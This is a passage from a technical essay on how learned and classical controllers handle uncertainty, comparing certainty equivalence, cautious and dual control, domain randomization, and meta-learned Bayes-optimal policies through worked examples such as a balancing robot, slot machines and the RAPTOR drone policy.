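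An average of 0.45 would guarantee that the tilt dies away if b took a new random value at every step, because a bad step would usually be followed by better ones. But a real robot keeps the motor it was built with, so the average gives no such guarantee. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes varying the parameters at each step, which gives robustness mainly in an average sense, from domain randomization, which draws one set and keeps it for the whole run.

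Their own score is the average cost over an endless run, which is infinite for any robot that the policy fails to stabilise. A single training robot at b = 0.4 would therefore force the gain above 1.25. The gap between average and worst case thus depends partly on the score. It narrows if the score covers a long enough run and the training set includes the extreme robots. Neither is guaranteed, because practice runs are finite and random draws may miss the extremes.

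The same paper describes a way to slide between the two designs. Instead of averaging the cost J over systems, the designer minimises

(1/t) · log(average of e^(tJ))

which gives more weight to badly controlled systems as t rises. With t near zero this is the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the worst case. Applied to the robot's squared tilt at the next step, it would move the gain from 1.2 to 1.36. Fujinami's team had no proof that training converges with this score, although it did in their simulation of an inverted pendulum.

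### A range that turns out to be wrong

If damage lowers a motor's response to 0.2, all three controllers fail. Even the robust controller fails, because its worst-case design covers only motors with responses between 0.4 and 1.8.

The stated range is still useful. Under the worst-case gain, the tilt of every robot in the range shrinks by at least 4.5% per step, so if it grows by 23% instead, b must be outside the range. Somebody who has only the number 1.36 can see that the tilt is growing, and a plain limit on tilt might catch it in time, but they would need the range to see that the growth contradicts the design's assumption and to work out from its size that the motor is too weak.

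With noise, the contradiction takes longer to appear. *Minimal Experiments for Robust Stabilization* (2026) formalises the idea as the set of all models that could have produced the recorded inputs and measurements, given a stated bound on the errors. Suppose errors can shift the measured tilt by up to 0.1. If the tilt goes from 1 to 1.23 in one step, b must be between about 0.13 and 0.27, so the stated range is wrong. If the tilt goes from 0.1 to 0.123, b could be anything from −0.5 to 0.9, and the engineers have learned almost nothing because the command was too small compared with the noise.

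Stating a wider range from the start would not avoid the problem. A motor with b = 0.2 needs a gain above 2.5 and one with b = 1.8 needs a gain below 1.39, so no fixed gain works for both. For this robot, one gain can cover a range only if the strongest motor is less than five times as strong as the weakest. The original range was already close to that limit, at 4.5 times. Beyond the limit, an accurate range is not enough, and the controller has to learn something about b while it runs.

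### How caution can prevent learning

The most direct way to use uncertainty at run time is to keep a running estimate of b, with its variance, and recompute the cautious gain at every step. This method can fail when the uncertainty is large.

Suppose the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The cautious gain drops to 1.5/(1 + 4) = 0.3. If the true response is 1, as estimated, the tilt is multiplied by 1.2 at each step and keeps growing. Certainty equivalence would have brought this robot upright in one step.

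The weak command also teaches the controller very little. If random noise with variance Q disturbs each step, then after a command u the variance of b goes from σ² to

σ²Q/(u²σ² + Q)

With a tilt of 1 and Q = 1, the cautious command has size 0.3 and lowers the variance from 4 to 2.9. The certainty-equivalent command has size 1.5 and would lower the variance to 0.4, but the average squared tilt at the next step would be 9 instead of 1.8 (leaving out the noise itself). The cautious command risks what control theorists call the *turn-off phenomenon*, in which high uncertainty weakens the command and the weak command keeps the uncertainty high.

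How serious this is depends on whether b changes. If b is constant, the growing tilt eventually leads to larger commands, from which the program learns more about b. In the example above, if the noise is zero, the tilt rises from 1 to 1.34 in two steps while the variance falls to 1.8, and after four steps the tilt is back below 1. If b may drift, the program has to add variance at every step to allow for that. If it adds 0.5 per step, eight quiet steps with hardly any command raise the variance from 0 to 4 and reduce the gain from 1.5 to 0.3, so the controller barely responds to the next gust. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of lecture notes from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark, therefore recommends cautious control for systems with constant or nearly constant parameters and calls it unsuitable for time-varying systems in general.

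An accurate uncertainty estimate can therefore make a controller less safe if it is used in the obvious way. The estimate in this example was correct, but the rule for acting on it failed because it accounted only for the uncertainty at the next step, not for how the current command would change the uncertainty later.

### Acting partly in order to learn

Around 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum observed that the best controller for an uncertain system tends to regulate the system and experiment on it at the same time, as *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) summarizes. Feldbaum called this *dual control*. A person does something similar when they pick up an unfamiliar hammer and give it a small swing before hitting anything.

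Like an ordinary adaptive controller, a dual controller uses past observations, but its planning also accounts for what each possible command would reveal and how much that information would improve later commands. It needs to plan at least two steps ahead, because with only one step left there is no later command to improve, and cautious control is then optimal.

In *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) measured the benefit on a two-step problem much like the robot, x' = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 plus noise. They simulated each controller 10,000 times in seven versions of the problem. In one version the prior mean of b was zero, so b was as likely to be negative as positive. Certainty equivalence and cautious control both began with a command of zero, because the expected effect of any command was zero, and both had an average cost of 24.1. The best first command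 was 1.67, which could have pushed the system the wrong way but revealed enough about b to cut the average cost to 17.6.

In the other six versions there was little or nothing to gain from experimenting. The cautious controller beat certainty equivalence every time and came within 5% of the lowest cost. With the prior mean at −0.5 instead of zero, for example, the cost was 17.2 under certainty equivalence, 12.53 under cautious control and 12.50 at the optimum. Bar-Shalom and Tse's approximate dual controller did slightly worse than cautious control there, at 12.65. Experimenting helped mainly where the controller would otherwise have learned nothing, and a two-step problem gives little evidence of how much it would help over a long run.

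*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) restates a theorem that the same two researchers proved about when experimenting can help. For linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if the commands do not affect how uncertain later estimates will be. A gust of wind satisfies that condition because pushing harder doesn't make the next gust more predictable. An unknown b violates it because the variance formula above contains u.

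The best dual controller is usually too hard to compute. Klenske and Hennig show that even for the one-dimensional system over two steps, the second command depends on the first in such a complicated way that the average cost has no closed formula, so they use sampling. Åström and Helmersson (1986), in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, computed the control law numerically for one similarly small system. For larger systems, engineers use approximations. Wittenmark (2002), in *Adaptive dual control*, describes a common one, which takes a cautious controller and adds a term to its cost function that rewards better parameter estimates, and therefore probing.

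An approximation can also keep a safety guarantee during experiments. *Optimistic robust linear quadratic dual control* (Umenberger and Schön, 2019) combines a controller that stabilises every system in the uncertainty set with probing aimed at the parameters that matter most for the task. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) runs a planned experiment first, then uses a robust controller that adjusts to the result. The method guarantees before the experiment how much the uncertainty will shrink. In a simulated example, this let the designers guarantee a cost level of 2.85 in advance, compared with an ideal of 2.65. The gap arose partly because the robust design is conservative.

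Unknown signs are the hardest case for any fixed rule. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, compare two small systems:

- In x' = ax + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1, no fixed gain on the current state stabilises both versions. But a policy that remembers one earlier state does, with u equal to −0.21 times that state.
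- In x' = x + bu, where b is either 1.1 or −1.1, no linear policy works, however much it remembers.

In the second system, a controller has to push, see which way the state moves, and respond accordingly, which no linear rule can do. Kjellqvist, in *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state*, found a policy of roughly this kind for a related problem in which the controller can measure the size of the state but not its sign. Engineers compute the size of the gain in advance, and the controller repeatedly learns and forgets the sign during operation.

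Fujinami and colleagues also point out that domain randomization becomes very similar to dual control if it allows any policy with a memory, however complicated. Training might then produce a policy that probes the machine when its response is uncertain, even if no one specified a variance for the policy to reduce.

### How much data each design needs

The robot has one state and one unknown number. The standard test case for larger systems is the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. The state x and command u are now lists of numbers, and the system is x' = Ax + Bu plus random noise, where A and B are tables of coefficients. Each step adds a cost that grows with the square of the state and the square of the command. Vernade and colleagues describe LQR as a well-understood case in which the lowest-cost controller is also provably stable. If engineers know A and B, they can compute the best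 gain directly. If not, they estimate A and B from experiments, and the question is how much the estimation error raises the cost.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that the extra cost of certainty equivalence is at most a constant times ε², where ε bounds the error in A and B. The best earlier guarantee, for a robust controller by Dean and colleagues, was a constant times ε. The square arises because the cost is flat near the best gain, so small errors add little to it. For the balancing robot, if engineers estimate b as 1 and it is really 1 + e, the gain of 1.5 leaves the tilt multiplied by −1.5e and the squared tilt by 2.25e². An error of 0.1 leaves about 2% of the squared tilt, and an error of 0.05 leaves about 0.6%.

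Estimation error typically shrinks like 1/√N with N samples, so certainty equivalence's extra cost shrinks like 1/N, while the earlier guarantee for the robust controller shrank only like 1/√N. Mania and colleagues also consider a controller that keeps learning while it runs. If it uses certainty equivalence and adds a little random noise to its commands, its total extra cost grows roughly like √T over T steps, which is nearly the best possible rate. The guaranteed bound for a comparable method built on the robust controller grows like T^(2/3). Random probing is therefore good enough in the long run for this class of systems, without calculating what is worth learning.

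This is the strongest theoretical result against the idea that controllers need uncertainty estimates, but its bound holds only if ε is already small. Mania and colleagues stress that ε must be much smaller than for the robust controller before certainty equivalence is sure to stabilise the system. In the robot's case the limit is an error of two-thirds, since 2.25e² exceeds 1 beyond that. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) restates the result with an explicit radius within which the certainty-equivalent gain exists, stabilises the true system and loses at most a constant times ε². The controller never uses ε. But anyone who relies on the theorem to argue that the controller is safe still needs an uncertainty estimate, because knowing that ε is inside the radius takes a bound on the model's error.

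Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare all three designs on this problem. They estimate A and B from N experiments and bound two things, the extra cost once N is large and the number of experiments that is enough for that bound to hold, known as the *burn-in time*. Constant factors and terms common to all three are left out here:

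| Design | Extra cost with much data | Burn-in time grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ · max(‖B‖, 1)¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d · ‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

H measures how sharply the cost rises when the parameters are wrong, and F measures how much information one experiment gives about them. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions from each direction in which the parameters can be wrong. The robust bound instead multiplies the largest contribution by the number of parameters, d. If four directions contributed 10, 1, 1 and 1, the trace would be 13 and the robust figure 40. Earlier work had shown that no method can beat the rate with the trace, so certainty equivalence and domain randomization are both optimal up to a constant when there is plenty of data. The new analysis improves the robust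 guarantee from 1/√N to 1/N. It is still unproved whether robust control is less efficient or only has a looser bound.

The ranking of the three methods changes when data is scarce. ‖P‖ is large for systems that are hard to control, and doubling it multiplies the burn-in bound by 1,024 for certainty equivalence and by 2,048 for domain randomization. The bound for robust control has two terms, and doubling ‖P‖ multiplies the first by only 16. The second depends on r, which measures how far the parameters can stray from their true values while one well-chosen gain still stabilises every system in that range. In the worst case 1/r² is on the order of ‖P‖¹⁰, but it is often far smaller.

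These burn-in times are all upper bounds on the data a design needs, and they can be extremely loose. Fujinami and colleagues give the example of x' = 1.05x + u plus noise, with a heavy penalty on commands, where only the 1.05 is unknown. The general theory gives r = 2 × 10⁻¹³ for this system, which makes 1/r² about 10²⁵. A direct calculation gives r = 0.75, which makes 1/r² about 1.8.

The example also shows how certainty equivalence can fail with a good estimate. Suppose the engineers estimate 1.01 instead of 1.05, an error of about 4%. Because the objective penalises commands heavily, the optimal controller for the estimated system does little more than is needed to stabilise it, subtracting 0.0424 times the state. This would give the estimated system a multiplier of 0.968, but it gives the real system a multiplier of 1.008, so the state slowly diverges. A robust controller designed for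 any set of values between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true one would have used larger commands and stabilised the system. An optimiser that treats its model as exact tends to use up the stability margin the model appears to offer.

In simulations of a three-dimensional system, repeated 500 times, domain randomization and robust control both stabilised the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. Domain randomization then improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. The proofs explain the early advantage of robust control but not that of domain randomization, which has the longest proven burn-in time of the three. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that its true burn-in time lies between those of the other two. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) similarly finds certainty equivalence optimal in the long run when the controller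 observes only part of the state. Before the burn-in time, though, a fixed robust controller that does not use the data can keep the extra cost bounded.

Domain randomization and the robust controller both use an explicit uncertainty estimate at design time in these proofs, so the success of domain randomization here doesn't show that controllers can do without one. This version of domain randomization first computes a confidence region, an ellipsoid around the estimated parameters that contains the true ones with a stated probability, and then draws training systems uniformly from that region. The robust controller uses the same region. In the drone studies, by contrast, engineers picked ranges that seemed sensible, such as 5% and 50% variations in mass.

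The region also shrinks as data accumulate, and the optimal rate depends on this shrinkage. Any spread in the training systems adds to the bound on the extra cost. On the balancing robot, if b is 1 and the engineer keeps training with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gain stays at 1.2 and each step leaves 30% of the tilt, no matter how many experiments have shown that b is 1. A fixed range chosen by hand becomes too wide after enough data, and it may still be too narrow if nobody checked it.

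The theory also assumes that the real system is linear and that only its coefficients are unknown. Under that assumption, and with enough data, the confidence region contains the true coefficients with high probability. But engineers often use domain randomization because they suspect that their simulator has the wrong form, and Fujinami and colleagues leave that case open. A confidence region computed from a healthy motor's data would not account for the chance that the motor later loses most of its strength.

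## Whether a policy can hold uncertainty without reporting it

No fixed gain can balance both a robot with a motor response of 0.2 and one with a response of 1.8, so a controller for both has to learn about the motor while controlling the robot. A policy with memory can do this without outputting an estimate. In theory, it may even act exactly as if it had computed an estimate and correctly allowed for the uncertainty in it.

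### How training leads to Bayesian behaviour

A *Bayesian* calculation starts with a probability for each possible situation, called the *prior*, and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*. A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if no other policy does better on average under the prior. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why training on many tasks pushes a policy with a memory towards this standard. The training repeats four steps:

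1. Draw a task θ at random from a distribution P(θ), and hide it from the policy.
2. Clear the memory and let the policy act, with its observations as the only clue to θ.
3. Record the loss.
4. Adjust the policy to lower the average loss over many such runs.

With enough runs, that average comes close to

sum over all θ of P(θ) × (expected loss on task θ)

A Bayesian decision-maker with the prior P(θ) would minimise the same quantity. A policy that reaches the minimum is therefore Bayes-optimal, even if nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

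A *two-armed bandit*, a pair of slot machines with unknown payout rates, shows how this happens. Suppose training draws each machine's rate uniformly between 0 and 1, and the policy pulls machine A first. In 3,000 such bandits, A pays on the first pull in about 1,500 and would pay on both of the first two pulls in about 1,000. A therefore pays two times in three after a win and one time in three after a loss. Machine B, still untried, pays half the time.

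The policy receives identical observations in all 1,500 bandits with a first win, so it has to use one rule for the whole group, and training favours the rule that does best on average. Machines with high win rates already appear in the group in the proportions that Bayes' rule would give, because they are more likely to produce a first win. If only one pull remains, the best rule is to stay with A after a win and switch to B after a loss.

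A policy can keep choosing well only if its memory distinguishes histories that call for different actions. Here the numbers of wins and losses on each machine are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary as useful for the task as the full history. After w wins and l losses, a machine pays next time with probability (w + 1)/(w + l + 2).

These counts also encode the uncertainty. Suppose A has 50 wins and 50 losses, B has one of each, and two pulls remain. Both machines have an estimated win rate of one half. Pulling A first gives about 1.00 wins on average, but pulling B first gives 1.05, because a win raises B's estimate to 0.6, and after a loss the policy can use the last pull on A, whose estimate is still one half. A Bayes-optimal policy therefore picks B because less is known about it. Its action depends on how uncertain the estimate is, although it never outputs the estimate or its uncertainty.

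The argument depends on training reaching the minimum, which requires enough runs and a network that can represent the solution. Ortega and colleagues call this a very strong assumption.

### Networks compared with exact solutions

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using 14 tasks simple enough for the exact Bayesian solution to be known. In ten of the tasks, a recurrent network predicted the next observation, such as a coin flip or a draw from a normal distribution. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each run lasted 20 steps, and the team trained ten networks per task.

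The trained networks made almost the same predictions as the exact solutions and collected almost the same rewards. Networks that started from different random weights also converged on the same behaviour.

The team then compared the internal states. They fitted a translator that converted the network's memory into the exact solution's summary, and the translated state still produced the right output. Translation in the other direction often failed, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. For example, the exact solution is in the same state, two heads and one tail, after heads-tails-heads and after tails-heads-heads. A network's state may differ between the two sequences, and that difference can't be recovered from the counts.

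The behavioural match is stronger evidence than the internal one. The internal states were often no closer to the exact solution after training than before it. An untrained recurrent network tends to reach a different state after each history, and a good enough translator can work out the counts from that state. In the ten prediction tasks, the network's output was a probability distribution, so it reported uncertainty about the next observation. Only the four bandit tasks show a policy that acts on uncertainty without reporting it, and they are far simpler than flying a drone.

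### Reading beliefs out of the memory

If the memory contains a posterior, engineers might be able to extract it and use it as a warning. The usual tool is a probe like the one that recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio from RAPTOR's hidden state. That probe gave only a best guess, so its success doesn't show that the memory also records how reliable the guess is.

Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, argue that even recovering the whole posterior with a probe would prove little. A network that merely stored its last ten measurements would pass, because a powerful probe could do the Bayesian calculation itself. They use the term *readout fallacy* for the mistake of crediting that calculation to the network. Their stricter test also checks whether the network has discarded the raw measurements, as it would if it had really summarized them.

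They applied it to recurrent networks that tracked a moving quantity through noisy measurements, with a noise level that varied from run to run. This is close to what a controller's memory has to do. The standard solution, the *Kalman filter*, gives less weight to new measurements when they are noisy. The networks tracked the quantity accurately, but the posterior was considerably harder to recover from their memory than from a simple store of recent measurements, and became harder still during training. Cutting the memory from 13 units to 5, which should have encouraged compression, made no difference.

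A likely reason is that the training score was the squared error of the best guess. A correct error bar earned no credit, so the network needed to keep information about uncertainty only if it improved the guess. In another experiment, networks trained to combine two noisy signals over a narrow range of signal strengths estimated the quantity well, but their implied uncertainty was the same every time.

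Later studies of other kinds of model also suggest that what the memory holds depends on what training rewards. In *SkyNet* (2026), a card-playing program's hidden state kept no linear trace of the hidden cards until its designers added extra training outputs to encourage one. Even then the traces were modest. For one hidden quantity, the true difference in score, R² rose from −1.06 to −0.33, which is still worse than always guessing the average. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a model of movement in a grid world did develop information about goals that probes could read, although nobody had labelled the goals in its data. But probes did worse on versions trained for more than 100,000 steps, so engineers relying on such a probe would have to retest it after every round of training.

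The clearest positive result comes from language models that learned from a teacher with explicit beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) trained them to imitate a Bayesian assistant that infers a traveller's preferences from their choice of flights. Probes recovered beliefs consistent with the assistant's, both before and after an update. Designers could similarly try training a controller to imitate an exact filter, but they would have to write that filter first.

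A belief that can be read out of a policy may not be the one that drives its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) therefore estimates an agent's beliefs about its position, a key and a door both from its internal activity and by asking it. For a machine, the equivalent check would be whether the controller's commands become more cautious when a probe of its internal activity shows more uncertainty.

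### Outside the training distribution

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only for the prior it was trained on. With domain randomization, that prior is the range the engineers chose for mass, thrust and other parameters.

Suppose the balancing robot's policy was trained on motor responses between 0.4 and 1.8, and its memory works like an exact Bayesian calculation. If the true response is 0.2, the posterior can't include it. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on 0.4, the nearest allowed value, so the policy's implied estimate becomes more certain but stays wrong.

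The robot may still be safe. The ideal gain for a response of 0.4 is 1.5/0.4 = 3.75. At the robot's actual response of 0.2, this gain multiplies the tilt by 1.5 − 0.2 × 3.75 = 0.75 at each step, so the robot recovers, whereas all three fixed gains from the earlier comparison let it fall. By the same calculation, the adaptive policy would eventually settle on a stabilising gain for any response between about 0.13 and 3.0. No single gain can cover nearly as wide a range, which is an argument for adaptation. But at a response of 0.1 the tilt grows by 12.5% per step, and the policy's implied estimate is just as certain as it was at 0.2.

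The calculation also makes real networks look better than they are, because the theory doesn't cover how a network will respond to observations unlike any from its training. Ortega and colleagues note that the response depends on how well the network generalises, and that runs longer than those in training are a particular risk.

A fault in the middle of a run raises a different problem, which is how quickly the policy responds to the change. Suppose a slot machine with 50 wins and 50 losses breaks and never pays again. After five more losses, the estimated win rate has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.48, because the prior rules out any change in the payout rate. A policy trained on motors that keep the same strength throughout each run may be just as slow to respond when one loses power. Training on motors that sometimes fail partway would help, but only if somebody anticipated that failure.

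### Known odds and unknown odds

Even with a sensible prior, a Bayes-optimal policy does not distinguish between what economists call *risk*, where the odds are known, and *ambiguity*, where they are not. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues explain the difference in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) with transparent boxes of ten marbles. The player chooses a box and receives a payoff for a marble drawn from it at random. Green pays 1, white pays nothing and red costs 1. The player doesn't know what blue pays.

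Suppose one box contains only white marbles. The table shows whether three kinds of player would prefer it to another box. The first two kinds assume a blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or 1.

| Player | White box or five green and five red | White box or ten blue |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Dislikes risk | White | White |
| Dislikes ambiguity only | Indifferent | White |

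The Bayes-optimal player values an even gamble and a complete unknown equally, because both are worth zero on average. Aversion to variable payoffs can't replace aversion to ambiguity, because it also rules out the even gamble.

A more pessimistic prior doesn't reproduce the third player's behavior either. Suppose someone avoids a box with unknown contents because they expect it to hold mostly red marbles. If red and green swap payoffs, the same expectation should make them choose that box. In thought experiments by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, people still avoid the box after the swap. Grau-Moya and colleagues model this behavior with several priors at once and judge each option by the prior that makes it look worst, which is close to robust control.

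A Bayes-optimal drone policy treats gusts with measured statistics and air that nobody has flown through the same way if its prior gives them the same crash risk. If crashes are common enough and penalized heavily enough in training, the policy will avoid both. But it isn't any more cautious when the prior itself is a guess, and those are the situations that worry safety engineers.

As a remedy, Grau-Moya and colleagues used an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. They trained 20 networks on red, white and green marbles. The networks gave similar values to familiar boxes, but their values differed when a box contained new colours. They then trained a second policy on boxes that also contained blue marbles. For each option, this policy received the mean and standard deviation of the 20 values, and it learned how to respond when the values differed. The test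 boxes contained yellow marbles, which neither the ensemble nor the second policy had been trained on. The standard deviation rose with the number of yellow marbles.

The policy avoided yellow marbles if blue ones had lost money in training, and sought them out if blue ones had made money. The method therefore teaches a policy to seek or avoid novelty depending on which the designers' examples reward, and a designer who wants caution has to supply unfamiliar situations that end badly.

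The remedy is partly implicit, because nobody wrote the rule that turns the ensemble's disagreement into an action. But it still uses explicit uncertainty at run time, because the ensemble keeps running after training and its standard deviation, which estimates how far the values may be wrong, affects the policy's choice. Li and colleagues' walking robot, by contrast, used an ensemble only in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit what the second policy could see, because with full information about the box it might have learned to ignore the ensemble. Their result therefore gives little support to the idea that memory alone can produce caution about the unknown.

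### Whether to adapt or to avoid

A policy can also handle the unknown by avoiding it. Policies trained on recorded data often do this because their designers penalise actions that are rare in the recordings, as Li and colleagues did. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues argue in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) that this approach is too cautious.

One example is a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which one, but the policy can't always read it. Suppose the policy assigns the doors probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A policy without memory tries the first door, and if that is locked, it tries the same door forever. It gets out 40% of the time. A policy that remembers its failures always gets out, after two attempts on average. Pessimism doesn't help the policy without memory, because no door is more than 40% likely to be unlocked.

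In another example, a driver has plenty of data about the main road and little about a side street that may be quicker. A pessimistic policy never uses the side street, while an adaptive one tries it and turns back if the traffic is bad. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal policy for recorded data is in general adaptive, and that the best memoryless policy can do far worse.

Their own algorithm adapts using an explicit belief, not implicitly. It gives each member of an ensemble a weight, and after every step it multiplies that weight by e^(−error²), where the error is the gap between the member's prediction and what happened. If two members start with equal weights and have errors of 0 and 1, their weights become 0.73 and 0.27 after rescaling to sum to 1. The policy receives these weights as an input at run time.

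The gains in their experiments were mostly small. After training on 1,000 mazes, the adaptive policy solved 79% of new ones and the pessimistic policy 75%, with margins of error of about four points. With only 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on standard simulated robots relatively minor, and suggest that the data there rarely left several hypotheses plausible.

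*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea with a policy that relies on its memory. In a small demonstration with two slot machines, the data contained only pulls of one, which paid out half the time. A heavily penalised policy never tried the unseen machine. The adaptive policy tried it briefly and kept whichever was better. It lost a little when the unseen machine was worse and gained a lot when it was better.

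On 33 simulated datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. It used no uncertainty penalty, although the walking robot had needed one. But its training still used an uncertainty estimate, cutting imagined runs short wherever ensemble members disagreed too much.

### When the first wrong trial is fatal

All these examples allow a second attempt. If every wrong door in the room were fatal, the adaptive policy would survive 40% of the time, the same as the policy without a memory, because it would have no chance to use what it learned from a wrong first door.

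The slot machines show what a Bayes-optimal policy does in such a case. Suppose there are 100 pulls and the familiar machine earns 50 in total. The unseen machine either pays 1 every time or, with probability q, causes a wreck on the first pull that costs C and ends the run. Trying it is better on average if

100(1 − q) − Cq > 50, or q < 50/(100 + C)

If a wreck carries no penalty beyond the lost winnings, the policy should try the machine whenever q is below 50%. If the penalty is 10,000, it should do so only when q is below about 0.5%. A Bayes-optimal policy can therefore be very cautious, but only because of q and C, which the designers set through the training tasks. If those tasks contain no wrecks, q is zero and the policy tries the machine at once. Recordings of normal operation usually contain few wrecks or none, so they are a poor guide to q.

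Adaptation still protects against dangers that give a harmless warning first. The driver can see the traffic before getting stuck, and a drone carrying a water bottle climbs slowly before it hits anything. So the case for adapting depends on how often the machine will get such a warning in time to respond. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a position paper partly by the same researchers, still favours adaptation where a policy will go on improving in use. It accepts that pessimism naturally suits safety requirements where the stakes are high, and that an adaptive policy may need some of it.

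Ordinary trial and error has the same difficulty. *Trial without Error* (2017) points out that standard reinforcement learning avoids catastrophic actions only after trying them. Even trying them may not be enough. After one program mastered the video game Pong, its probability of taking an action defined as catastrophic kept varying between about one in a billion and 0.3. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, because any untried action could be a disaster.

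A drone policy can crash thousands of times in simulation, where crashes do no harm, and never need to crash in reality. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) argues, however, that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet situations that their training left out. This argument is more convincing for a household robot than for a drone that only holds its height, because the drone's engineers may be able to list and simulate most of the hazards.

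For the remaining dangers, the same paper proposes that the agent recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a supervisor what to do. It proves that, under certain assumptions, such an agent performs nearly as well as the supervisor and needs less help over time. One assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The agent therefore needs a measure of how far the present situation is from its past experience, which is close to a run-time uncertainty estimate. The argument for implicit Bayesian behaviour does not imply that a policy's memory will contain such a measure, unless the training tasks rewarded it.

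*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the supervisor with an option to abstain, which always earns a safe reward of zero. Some machines, such as a robot arm that can stop, have an option like this. A drone in mid-air doesn't, because cutting its motors would make it fall.

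## What controllers without reported uncertainty have achieved

Several learned controllers that report no uncertainty perform very well. One flies drones whose weights differ by a factor of 75. Another drives in simulation for the equivalent of 17.5 years between incidents. These results would be hard to explain if a controller had to estimate its own uncertainty to behave safely. They are the best evidence against the strong reading of premise 5, that only a run-time uncertainty estimate gives enough protection.

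The successes of controllers without reported uncertainty are weaker evidence against uncertainty estimates in general, because the designers still had to decide how far the world might differ from their simulator, and their tests left out many of the conditions in which failure is most likely.

### One policy for ten drones

Eschmann and colleagues wanted a single policy that could fly almost any quadrotor without retuning. They first tried reinforcement learning on a policy with memory, using randomly drawn quadrotors, but saw no sign that it would converge. They succeeded by training one student policy to imitate 1,000 specialised teachers. Each teacher had access to the full state of its own simulated vehicle, including the motor speeds and any outside force. The student flew each vehicle without a label identifying it, and training moved its motor commands toward those of the matching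 teacher.

The student received only position, orientation, speeds and its own last command, so it had to adapt implicitly to match the right teacher. Training took about 34 hours on a laptop for the teachers and another two for the student.

The vehicles' masses in training ranged from 20 grams to 5 kilograms, and their maximum thrust from 1.5 to 5 times their weight. The team meant to vary the ratio of mass to size uniformly, but used a normal distribution by mistake. The policy still flew the drones in the later tests, whose ratios had a standard deviation of 1.93, compared with 0.66 in training.

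The ten real quadrotors weighed between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms, and they differed in motors, propellers and flight software. When they flew a figure of eight every 10 seconds, their typical distance from the intended path was 7 to 19 centimetres. At 5.5 seconds per loop it was 17 to 29 centimetres. On the Crazyflie, a small research drone, the error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for a policy trained for that drone alone.

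The policy also coped with disturbances. One drone flew outdoors in 7 m/s wind with gusts of 10 m/s, and hovered with 1.2 kilograms of water bottles attached. A blow from below tipped another past 90 degrees, and it lost height but recovered. The policy also brought a drone under control after being switched on in mid-air, with an empty memory, while the drone was moving at 4.5 m/s.

This is strong evidence of fast adaptation, but not much evidence of caution. The student's training score was the squared difference between its commands and the teacher's. When several vehicles would explain the recent flight equally well, the student minimizes that score by giving the average of their teachers' commands.

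The balancing robot shows why this can be risky. A teacher given the motor's response b would use a gain of 1.5/b, which is 3 for a response of 0.5 and 1 for a response of 1.5. A student that doesn't yet have the data to distinguish the two robots would use a gain of 2. That multiplies the weak robot's tilt by 0.5 and the strong robot's by −1.5, so the strong robot tilts further in the opposite direction. The cautious gain of 1.2 would have reduced the tilt of both. Without noise, the response can be calculated after one step, so the student's next command can be correct. The method therefore suits machines that can survive a short period of wrong commands.

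The teachers also never have to experiment or act cautiously out of ignorance, because each one trains on a single vehicle, so the student has no examples of either behaviour to copy. The argument that training on many tasks leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour doesn't apply directly to RAPTOR, because its student learns to match its teachers rather than to get the best average result.

### Outside the training range

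Eschmann's team deliberately tested some conditions that the training had left out, and came across others by accident.

| Condition | In training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible frame | Rigid frames only | Stable flight |
| Two- and three-blade propellers on one drone | Four identical propellers | Stable flight, followed paths |
| Flights of 50 seconds or more | Sequences of 5 seconds | No visible decline |
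| Thrust 12 times the weight (simulation only) | At most 5 times | Stable, but with a large height error |
| Velocity signal that arrives late | No delay | Slow vertical oscillation on some drones |

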